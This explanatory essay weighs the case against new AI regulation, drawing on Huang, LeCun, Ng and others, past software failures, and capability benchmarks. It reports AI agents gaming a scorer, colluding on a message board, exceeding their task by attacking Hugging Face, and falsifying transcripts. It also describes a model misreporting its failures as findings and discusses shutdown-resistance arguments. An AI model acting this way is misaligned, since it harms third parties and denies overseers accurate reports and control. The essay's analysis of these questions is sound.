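# The case against new AI regulation from current capabilities and market self-correction

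## What is the argument, and who makes it?

One common case against new AI regulation combines two arguments. The capability argument is that existing AI systems are too limited to warrant special rules, because they are not sentient (able to have experiences such as pain or pleasure) and are not close to human-level AI, which could do most intellectual work about as well as people. The market argument is that commercial pressure, backed by existing law, will steer AI towards beneficial systems without new rules. New regulation here means binding rules specific to AI, rather than general law on fraud, negligence, product safety or discrimination. Researchers and investors have made versions of this case since the mid-2010s. Its most prominent advocate in 2026 is Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips are used to train and run the largest AI models.

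### Huang's version

On 15 September 2026, Huang told the audience at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's conference in San Francisco, "We don't need any new laws," as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*. Earlier in the same keynote, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, had called on the industry to slow down. Huang disagreed because "market forces are already there", as Ingham (2026) quotes him in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*. He said a company should not release a product if it is unsure what the product can do or whether it is safe, and should pause if it feels it is losing control. According to Сизов (2026), in *Нам не потрібне регулювання ШІ — каже Дженсен Хуанг з Nvidia*, Huang regards safety as an engineering problem and AI as hardware and software that people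 made, so he thinks people can govern it with the laws they already have.

He explained his position in more detail over the following week. At an AI event that King Charles hosted in Scotland on 17 September, he said that social media is a product, while AI is a technology underlying many products, and that governments should regulate the products. Healthcare and transport already have their own rules. According to The Next Web's *Regulate the products* (2026), he likened an untested AI system to an omelette or an aircraft engine that is not ready for release. He also said that authorities should watch for deployments that go wrong and add to existing law where necessary.

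Huang gave his fullest account in a *New York Times* podcast with Ezra Klein on 23 September. Much of it concerned an incident in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Next Web's summary, *'Don't ship the product'* (2026), Huang blamed two engineering failures. OpenAI had not contained the agents or made clear to them which routes to their objective were off limits. He backed outside safety auditors and denied that anyone was pushing the labs to ship untested products. If a lab cannot contain its experiments, he said, "we have to shut the labs down". In *AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down*, Jacobs (2026) quotes him on the law in general: "we have lots of laws and regulations. Apply it."

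The Dreamforce rule fits the Hugging Face attack badly. The agents escaped during a test, so a decision not to ship would not have prevented the attack, and customers had no product to stop buying. Huang's answer for cases like this is the fear of lawsuits. He spoke of civil and possibly criminal liability so large that a lab would have to stop. His full position, which is much more defensible than the slogan, therefore relies on the market, the courts and existing product regulators, with no new rules on how labs develop general models.

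Huang's earlier statements also differed somewhat from this argument. In an Associated Press interview on 16 June 2026, he accepted a need for some government regulation and safety standards (Boak, 2026, *Jensen Huang on his relationship with Trump*). He compared AI with the car, to which society adapted by building pavements and crossings. In January 2023 he had already predicted that AI would need regulation and social norms (The Star, 2023, *Nvidia CEO says AI will need regulation, social norms*). Later that year Nvidia endorsed the Biden administration's voluntary safety commitments, as Finkle announced for the company in *NVIDIA Lends Support to Washington’s Efforts to Ensure AI Safety*.

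Huang may have changed his mind between June and September, or "regulation" may have covered different things in the two interviews. Boak paraphrases the June remark and doesn't tie it to a particular rule, and supporting standards for particular products would be consistent with both interviews. According to 凤凰网科技's *黄仁勋再对AI公司放话* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, Huang told Klein that he would certainly add rules for robotaxis if the present ones had gaps.

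### The argument in steps

Huang's remarks, like most short statements of the case, skip several steps. Set out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Existing AI systems are not sentient and not near human level.
2. Only systems that are sentient or near human level would need rules of their own.
3. Markets and existing law handle the lesser harms that other systems cause.
4. Early rules are costly: they slow useful products, and they fix in law guesses about a technology that is still changing.
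5. So lawmakers should make no new rules for AI now.

Describing today's AI systems as neither sentient nor near-human does not by itself show that they need no new regulation. Asbestos is not sentient either, and that doesn't settle how to regulate it. The conclusion follows if we add the premise that only sentient or near-human systems need special rules. The usual defense of that premise is that markets and existing law take care of anything less. So the capability argument looks independent of the market argument but depends on it for its least obvious premise.

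The market claim, by contrast, can stand alone if one drops the word "lesser". If customers and courts can keep the harms of any AI system in check, it hardly matters how capable the system is. Huang argues this way, and he has to. On 6 September 2026, nine days before Dreamforce, he declared that OpenAI's Astra model had achieved AGI, or artificial general intelligence, a loose synonym for human-level AI. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts two earlier declarations, and in March Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. Researchers tend to use a stricter test, which requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and the economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that AI had "absolutely" not met it. Whichever definition is right, someone who believes that AGI has arrived cannot also oppose rules on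 the ground that AI is still far from human level. But without that ground, the case against rules is much harder to defend, because markets and courts must cope with whatever human-level systems can do, not just with faulty chatbots.

The claim about cost is relevant but cannot settle the matter by itself, since worthwhile rules, such as requiring seat belts, also cost money. A rule should be judged by whether it prevents more harm than it causes, and the economist John Cochrane bases his own test for regulation on that comparison. Huang would count delay as a further harm, because he thinks speed itself improves safety. Goldman Sachs published his argument for this in late 2023. If he is right, a rule that delays development also delays the safeguards.

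A cautious supporter can combine the cost claim with a modest version of the market claim, which is that markets prevent harm better than the rules legislators would actually write, even if they don't prevent it well. This version of the argument seems the hardest to refute because it doesn't assume that AI is weak or that markets are perfect.

### What the market has to do

Commercial pressure works well when buyers can judge a product's quality and are the ones harmed if it is bad. A café that serves sour milk loses its regulars within days, without any need for an inspector. Economists call it information asymmetry when buyers can't judge the quality, and an externality when the harm falls on someone else.

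An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the price doesn't reflect it. If someone hires a loud band for a garden party, the host pays the band and the neighbours lose sleep, but neither the host nor the band has a commercial reason to turn the volume down. Hugging Face was in the neighbours' position when OpenAI's agents attacked it, because it had no part in the test. Externalities can also be good, and supporters of the market argument rightly point out that a rule that slows a useful AI system takes benefits away from people who would never have paid for it.

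Information asymmetry means that the seller knows more about a product's quality or danger than the buyer does. The standard example is a used car whose owner knows that the gearbox slips, while the buyer does not. George Akerlof explained the effect in 1970: buyers who cannot tell sound cars from bad ones offer a middling price for all of them, so owners of sound cars keep theirs, and the average car for sale gets worse. A business that buys access to an AI model can try it for a week, but it cannot see the results of the developer's own tests. Markets have their own remedies, including warranties, reputations and independent inspectors, such as the auditors Huang supports.

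Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. If a dog's owner must pay when the dog bites a postman, the owner has a reason to buy a lead, and no law about leads is needed. The market argument depends on liability because it makes people take account of the harm they cause to outsiders. It works only if the postman can find the owner, prove whose dog it was and collect the money.

Huang is consistent on this point. 凤凰网科技 reported that in the Klein interview he objected to AI companies that ask for regulation while seeking relief from antitrust or product liability law. The market argument relies on liability to protect everyone except the customer, so a defender who exempted developers from it would remove that protection.

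### Not yet, or not ever

The word "now" in the conclusion is ambiguous. Some opponents of new rules think the time for them has not yet come, while others think it never will. Both groups vote the same way on any bill this year, but they need quite different evidence to support their positions.

The argument from current capabilities can only support delaying regulation, because a claim about existing systems stops applying when better ones replace them. Ruling out regulation permanently would require the further claim that AI will never approach human level, which few people in the field still maintain. The drawbacks of early rules are also only a reason to wait, since lawmakers learn more as the technology settles. Only the market argument could apply indefinitely, because if customers, competitors and courts can correct problems now, they might still do so in 2040.

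Huang seemed to oppose new AI regulation permanently when he spoke at Dreamforce, but only for now when he spoke in Scotland two days later. His position on products is clearly "not yet", since he would fill gaps in regulation as they appear. His position on the labs is less clear. In July 2026 he told Axios that policymakers should avoid restricting the technology over scenarios that have not materialised, which suggests that he would accept restrictions once harm has happened. Anyone who says "not yet" needs some trigger for regulation, such as an accident, a test result or a level of capability, because without one they would postpone it indefinitely.

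### How the case developed

Early versions of the argument were mostly about AI's capabilities at the time. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots with worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a problem that might come one day, though nobody had yet set foot on the planet.

A more formal statement followed in September 2016 from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that convenes a panel of experts every few years. In its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, the panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. It knew of no machine with lasting goals and intentions of its own, and it expected none soon. The panel also thought it misguided to regulate AI in general, because AI is not one thing and its risks differ by field.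 Huang's advice to regulate the products descends from this view. The panel still wanted government to be involved, and it recommended more technical expertise at every level of government so that officials could judge the AI they encountered.

This was a fair account of 2016, when the impressive AI systems classified photographs and played Go. The argument's weak point was always the inference that lawmakers could safely put off regulation because of what machines could not do then.

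Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, combined the two halves of the argument in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. ChatGPT was six months old, and several developers were asking for regulation. Andreessen replied that AI is code, is not alive and wants nothing. He argued that existing law already makes most misuse of AI by people a crime. He also compared his opponents to the supporters of Prohibition, who included sincere "Baptists" who campaigned against alcohol and "bootleggers" who profited from the ban. He cast large AI companies as the bootleggers, and wanted them to be free to build as fast as they could but without government protection from competitors.

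In 2024 the debate turned to California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety plans and a means of shutdown for very large models. Ng opposed it, arguing that governments should regulate applications of a technology rather than the technology itself. An electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, he said, and it makes sense to regulate the bomb. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, still argued from AI's current capabilities, which he compared unfavorably with a house cat's. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

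By 2026 the emphasis had shifted to the market argument. The day before Dreamforce, President Donald Trump called Huang during a speech in Los Angeles and, on speaker, described talk of AI risk as a hoax. *AI安全之争愈演愈烈，黄仁勋：无需任何新法律* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, reported the call and added that Trump's adviser David Sacks and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, both want AI companies to manage safety mainly by themselves. Huang still dismisses fears of extinction as a "distraction" without scientific grounding (Ruberry, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*, 2026). He used to support this by pointing to how little the machines can do, but now he says that engineers can control them.

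### Who stands to gain

Nvidia has a clear financial interest in avoiding a slowdown, since labs that slow down may buy fewer chips. Shortly before the AGI announcement, it reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, up 106% in a year by Roytburg's figures. Huang has also lobbied Trump and members of Congress against limits on chip sales and against separate AI rules in each state, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*. But his opinions match Nvidia's interests less closely than they seem to. He told Klein that the computing power labs use to evaluate models could grow tenfold, and Nvidia would presumably sell much of it, so a law that made testing compulsory might suit the company well.

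Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and a compliance department is a heavier burden for them than for Google. Trump says he rejects a slowdown because the United States must keep its lead over China, Ingham reported.

The other side also has money at stake. Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI suspect them of regulatory capture, which is the bending of rules or regulators to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. A costly safety regime could keep smaller rivals out. Huang told Axios that some companies hope for regulations "to their advantage". A year earlier, at a Paris press briefing covered by Fortune (2025), he said Amodei thinks AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei has since asked for a narrow waiver of antitrust law so that labs can agree on safety standards. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller developer that competes with those labs, called this "a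 cartel by any other name". Jacobs reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI already face an antitrust suit over an agreement to slow development. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) also quotes Huang's remarks at a Goldman Sachs conference, where he attributed the alarm about hacking to an industry with security products to launch.

Some people who worry about AI don't profit from worrying. Jacob Coxon gave up a research job at Anthropic in September 2026 to warn that AI could kill everyone. More than 1,300 lab employees signed a letter about the competitive pressure not to slow down, though many of them presumably profit from rapid AI development.

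Someone's interest in a conclusion is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't show that they are false. The interest matters most when a claim is hard to check. When Huang says that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification while most labs put 80% into capability, listeners have only his word about his own company and its customers. But anyone can compare the claim that markets punish unsafe AI with what customers and courts have done. Both sides have large interests, so a reader who rejected arguments because of the motives behind them would have to reject them all.

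### What the law already requires

Many developers already face AI rules, so for them "no new rules" now means no further rules. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, and neither law requires developers to get a licence. Illinois has also adopted a transparency law.

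The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone its requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. They also agreed to postpone the requirements for AI inside regulated products to August 2028.

The United States has no comparable federal statute. In June 2026 the White House issued an order on advanced AI innovation and security, and Boak reported that month that Trump had signed an order for voluntary government screening of new models before release. In September, 鲍's *黄仁勋：AI安全无需新立法，市场力量已足够* listed bills before Congress, including the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act. That act would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown if a system showed signs of running out of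 control. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would have the National Security Agency plan against foreign theft of AI technology. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to halt work on superintelligent AI until federal safety review exists, but his bill had not become law by early December.

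## Does a dangerous system have to be sentient or near human level?

California's transparency act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whether or not they are sentient. The incidents that developers must report include weapons threats, major cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, according to a press release from the California State Senate. If step 2 of the argument is right that only sentient or near-human systems need rules of their own, legislators chose the wrong threshold. Step 2 is a claim about what makes any system dangerous, so checking it doesn't require measuring today's systems.

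### Four properties that people run together

Sentience, general intelligence, goals and dangerous skills need not occur together in a machine. It is easy to assume they would, because human adults have the first three and often the fourth. A different kind of harm depends on each property.

A machine could harm people without being sentient. If a machine came to resent its makers, as in films, the resentment would hurt people only through what the machine did, and a machine without feelings could do the same things. Sentience also does not make something dangerous, since a mouse is almost certainly sentient and does not threaten human control. Sentience matters for harm to the system itself, because something that cannot feel cannot suffer.

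Some harms do require general intelligence, the ability to handle many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. To seize and keep power in a country, a system would have to win people over and recover when its opponents did something unexpected. A program that only predicts the shapes of proteins could not do either.

Here, a system pursues a goal if it chooses actions based on whether they lead to some result and tries others when those fail. A chess program does this without wanting anything. The expected harm is damage that nobody asked for, caused while the system works toward the result. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, considers autonomous agents the central threat, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

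A system can be misused if it is good at just one dangerous task. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company, reported that they had changed a program for proposing new medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalizing it. In under six hours it produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them, and making them is much harder than listing them. Still, a poisoner could already have used the program, even though it could do nothing except propose molecules.

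### LeCun and the house cat

Yann LeCun, who has left Meta and founded AMI Labs, makes the best-known scientific case that AI is too weak to need new rules. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, describes him as the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks.

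LeCun thinks that language models lack a model of the physical world, persistent memory and the ability to plan. LeCun and Manyika (2026) explain the reasoning in *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation. A world model predicts how an imagined action would change the present state of the world. Anyone with such a model can plan by choosing an outcome and searching for actions that the model predicts will lead to it. For example, someone who has never carried a sofa up a spiral staircase can work out beforehand that it has to go up on its end. LeCun says that a pure language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and doesn't search for the best outcome. He accepts that some newer systems generate many answers and pick the best, but he calls this "a very primitive form" of search. OODA Loop also quotes him as saying that people and animals have a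 special part of the brain for working memory, and that language models don't.

LeCun considers cats more capable than current AI systems. Econlib quotes an October 2024 *Wall Street Journal* column in which he credits cats with a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory, some reasoning and a capacity for planning. He wrote that before we worry about controlling machines much smarter than ourselves, we need "the beginning of a hint of a design" for one smarter than a house cat.

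LeCun had calculated that February that a cat's 800 million neurons, with about 2,000 connections each, have 1.6 trillion connections in total, about as many as the largest language models had adjustable parameters. He concluded that size couldn't explain the gap and that the field was missing something conceptually big. A linguist relayed this argument in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) but objected that a living synapse is far more complicated than a parameter. He added that "smart" can mean many things, and that cats can't summarise the news.

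LeCun has restated the case several times in 2026. In April he told an audience in Rhode Island that AI systems "are completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He said that, at the very best, researchers might be on a good path to human-level intelligence within five years. His company, AMI Labs, had just raised over $1 billion to build world models, so he also has a financial interest in the claim that language models are a dead end.

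In November LeCun added a comparison of training data, which 凤凰网科技 reported. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours and has received about two megabytes a second through the optic nerve, or roughly 115 terabytes in total. He infers that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone. The comparison supports this less well than it seems to, because children born blind miss nearly all of that data and still grow up with human intelligence, so the raw quantity of visual data can't be what matters. Developers also train current models on images and sound, so his conclusion about text could be true but have little bearing on the systems on sale.

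### Research and products

In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, LeCun favoured "regulating a particular application rather than a technology", according to The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021). In 2023 he told *WIRED* that regulating AI research and development made no sense. He pointed, as Huang later would, to the existing rules for industries such as pharmaceuticals (TechRadar's *AI is not the problem but regulation might be a big one* summarises the interview). He also thinks that rules on research would strengthen the biggest companies by shutting out open models, which anyone can download and modify.

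LeCun accepts that weak AI can do harm. In *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, LeCun (2023) told a Senate committee that bad actors would use AI, as they use every new technology, for things like phishing scams and misinformation. He also welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements and on standards for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Developers can red-team a model long before they put it into a product, so he drew a less clear line between research and products in this testimony, which he gave as Meta's chief AI scientist, than in his interviews.

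He told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that there is "no question" that machines will surpass human intelligence in most areas, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. Once they do, his argument from the cat will no longer apply, though his argument for regulating products still could.

### Why a weak system can still be dangerous

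Even if LeCun is right that current AI is less intelligent than a cat, there is still good reason to worry. He said at Brown that companies are selling agents that act in the world, and that almost none of them can predict the results of what they do, which "might be dangerous". A toddler who releases a lorry's handbrake is dangerous for the same reason. Although a system that lacks a world model is less likely to carry out a long-range plot, it is more likely to cause harm by blundering.

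In Seoul in October, LeCun said that AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software development, it merely reproduces what people already know, the Korean outlet iNews24 reported. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that he said at another event there that language models don't reliably grasp physical laws. But breaking into computers doesn't require a grasp of physical laws. LeCun's exception for software development matters because much of the skill needed to write good software is also needed to find the holes in bad software.

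AI can also cause ordinary harms while it is well below human level. Gizmodo's *Meta’s Chief AI Guy Says Don’t Regulate Us* complained that LeCun was answering fears of the Terminator and ignoring biased image generators and disinformation. It also brought up Galactica, a research assistant from his own team at Meta, which the company took offline in 2022 after scientists found that it invented sources. These examples don't show that a new law is necessary.

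### If it has no aims, it is a tool

A better version of step 2, which doesn't mention cats, is that a system with no aims of its own is a tool, so rules should address the people who use it. Law works by giving people reasons to behave, such as the threat of prison, and a tool can't respond to those reasons. Rules for particular uses are also easier to write. In a statement that Senator Chuck Schumer's office published, Ng says he wants medical devices to be safe and software that assesses loan or insurance applicants to be fair. Lawmakers can say what they want in each of those cases, but nobody can list everything people will do with a general model.

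Andreessen makes a cruder version of the argument, in which restricting AI means "restricting math, software, and chips". Amodei replied, "Isn't your brain just math?" (Fortune, 2024). He is right that we can't judge how dangerous something is by what it is made of. But his reply doesn't answer Ng, whose argument doesn't depend on what AI is made of.

Calling AI a tool helps assign blame for harm, but lawmakers need to decide where to put the rule. Dynamite has no aims, yet governments license the people who make and store it rather than just punishing bombers afterward, because one bomber can kill many people and may not care about prison. Kitchen knives are regulated more lightly because one person with a knife can do less damage. An AI model that polishes phishing emails is more like a knife, while one that helped a novice make a nerve agent would be more like dynamite.

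Supporters can fairly answer that dynamite has a handful of uses and a language model has millions, so society would lose far more by requiring a licence for the model. That may well be decisive for many models. But this argument is about the benefits and drawbacks of licensing, and it would be just as strong if the model were sentient or as clever as a person.

### Competence without consciousness

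Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the classic reply about sentience in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He asks readers to imagine studying a program's code and finding that, once run, it will form and carry out a plan that destroys humanity. If they then learned that running the code would also make the machine conscious, their prediction wouldn't change, because they based it on the code. Russell concludes that the danger comes from the machine's competence, whether or not it is conscious.

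This seems right if a machine's behaviour follows from its program and its inputs. It doesn't settle how much competence a system needs to do serious damage, but what happened at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 shows that a system can need almost none.

Knight was then one of the largest traders of American shares. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, a technician updating the program that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges copied the new code to only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, a signal meant for the new code started an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function split customers' orders into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once the original orders were filled. In 2005, however, engineers had moved the counter used to stop it, and nobody had retested the function.

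So the program kept trading. In 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering about 397 million shares. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, but this set off the old function there as well. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost over $460 million. Investors rescued the firm within a week, and a competitor merged with it the following year.

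The program contained no AI and had no intelligence to compare with a cat's. It was dangerous because it traded very fast and Knight had connected it to the firm's money and to the stock market. The case still gives some support to the market argument. Knight bore most of the loss itself, and the SEC fined it $12 million under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to exchanges. That rule applies whatever software the broker uses, which is the sort of regulation LeCun and Ng recommend. The case shows that simple systems can do serious harm, but it doesn't justify a law on AI in general.

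### Goals with something left out

Knight's program malfunctioned, but a program can also do damage while following its instructions. On 6 May 2010 an investment firm used one to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures (75,000 contracts whose value follows the share market). The firm set it to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. As the market fell, high-speed traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. According to the regulators' joint report, it finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours.

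The Dow Jones index dropped by almost 1,000 points that afternoon, around 9%, and recovered most of the fall within minutes. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Economists still argue about how much of this "flash crash" the program caused, and a London trader later pleaded guilty to placing fake orders in the same market. But the instruction was clearly flawed, because the firm cared about the price and didn't include it.

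Russell thinks people always do something like this when they give a machine a goal. His example is a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee. If someone might switch it off, the robot has a reason to prevent that, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. LeCun often says that "Intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate", and that if it did, Einstein would have been rich and powerful. He is right, and Russell doesn't disagree. The coffee robot has a reason to stop people from switching it off even though it has no desire to dominate anyone.

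When the two argued about this on Facebook in 2019, LeCun answered that competent designers would add to the goal as soon as they saw bad behaviour. He has since proposed "objective-driven AI", in which designers build limits into the goal from the start, as TechRadar describes. The disagreement is therefore about whether people will notice what they left out of the goal in time to fix it. They probably will with a robot that fetches coffee in one office. Knight's engineers had 45 minutes, and their attempted fix made things worse. A more capable system would presumably leave people less time, and might work around the fix.

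LeCun told Forlini that the agents in OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and he blamed the badly designed test environment. He meant this as reassurance, but to anyone who shares Russell's worry, the problem is that agents can carry out an attack while doing exactly what they were asked.

### What sentience does bear on

Whether an AI system is sentient has little to do with how dangerous it is. Sentience matters for what people might owe to the system. If it could suffer, then training, copying or deleting it might wrong it, and there would be a case for rules to protect it from people. British law has recognised crabs and octopuses as sentient since 2022, out of concern for their welfare and not because anyone thought they were dangerous. If today's AI systems are not sentient, that would remove one possible reason for regulation, but it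 would not affect any of the reasons based on harm to people.

### Which versions of the premise survive

A system doesn't have to be sentient to be dangerous, because it can pursue goals without having feelings. It doesn't have to be near human level either, because skill at one task can be enough to do serious harm without general intelligence. Knight's system did serious harm without even that skill.

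Taking control from humanity, against people who are trying to prevent it, probably does require broad abilities, and someone who cares only about that danger can reasonably ask how close AI systems are to having them. The house cat is a poor comparison even for that question. Cats have had world models, memory and planning for millions of years without gaining that kind of control. A system that was good at persuasion and hacking might get quite far toward it even if it couldn't do physical chores such as loading a dishwasher.

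The tool version of the argument is strong for systems that act only when told to, as long as no single user can do enormous damage. It weakens as developers sell agents that choose their own steps, though a supporter can still say that the law should hold whoever deploys the agent responsible. Step 2 then depends on the market argument again, which works better for accidents like Knight's than for those that mainly hurt strangers.

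## Are today's systems too weak to need new rules?

The first step of the argument is that existing AI systems are neither sentient nor near human level. The claim about human level matters more here, because a system can be dangerous without being sentient, and there is no accepted test for sentience. There is no single test for human level either. Researchers measure whether AI can do paid work, plan experiments or prove theorems, and in late 2026, whether AI seems near human level depends heavily on which of these they pick.

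### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is one of the more direct tests of whether AI could replace a worker. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for money, in 23 fields such as architecture and animation. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. At launch, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. Much of the rest was below a professional standard, and some was incomplete or wouldn't open. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

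An agent that passes 41% of projects is closer to human level than it may sound, because the index compares it with a different specialist on every project. Hardly any single person could do as well on jobs spread over 23 professions.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested AI models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the first round gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders used the standards they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand the task over. The best models scored 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't mean AI is two-thirds of the way to doing the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low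 that 22% of its runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match an outside contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to recycle existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

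### Research and mathematics

Models look much stronger when the task is narrower. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well models choose experiments, a skill many researchers thought would stay human for longer. A model designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research problems and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing budget 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

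The proofs are more striking. OpenAI's AI solved the Yang–Mills problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The problem concerns the mathematical foundations of the theory behind the forces inside atomic nuclei. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists appointed by the company affirmed the computer-checked version in November, when the 1,147-page written proof was still unpublished. The same month, the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved a 2008 conjecture that limits how far quantum computers can outpace ordinary ones when the input has no special structure. Its research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had the proof by the third day, according to *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026).

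OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra lists scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with known answers, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. The ARC-AGI-3 result is some evidence against LeCun's claim that such systems can't plan. OpenAI also reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using an ordinary computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task.

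Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The phrase fits a system that settles a famous open problem and also mistakes its own configuration error for a discovery. Such a system is above human level at one thing and below it at another, so an average of the two is little use to a legislator. Step 1 is still defensible if "near human level" means being about as good as a competent person at nearly everything. But a list of what AI does well, with hacking near the top, is more useful for deciding whether to regulate it.

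### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the incident Huang attributed to poor engineering. OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at the company studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

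On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking test in which an agent must break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, and an internal prototype that was unusually persistent. OpenAI meant every agent to work alone. But a flaw in the test made some tasks impossible, and agents stuck on those started looking for ways to cheat. One of them set up a message board. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had found it, and by 13 July about 1,200 had used it to exchange over 70,000 messages and files.

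The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct string for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper describing the test and inferred from it that the automated scorer would also check how they had got the string, so they set out to fool the scorer. One agent acted as coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. Around 700 agents eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents expected, so their original trick would have worked.

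Many of the agents acknowledged in writing that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that the task was impossible and its peers were already attacking, and concluded, "We should continue." Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) also describes an agent that proposed emailing a real person and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it. Only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR examined.

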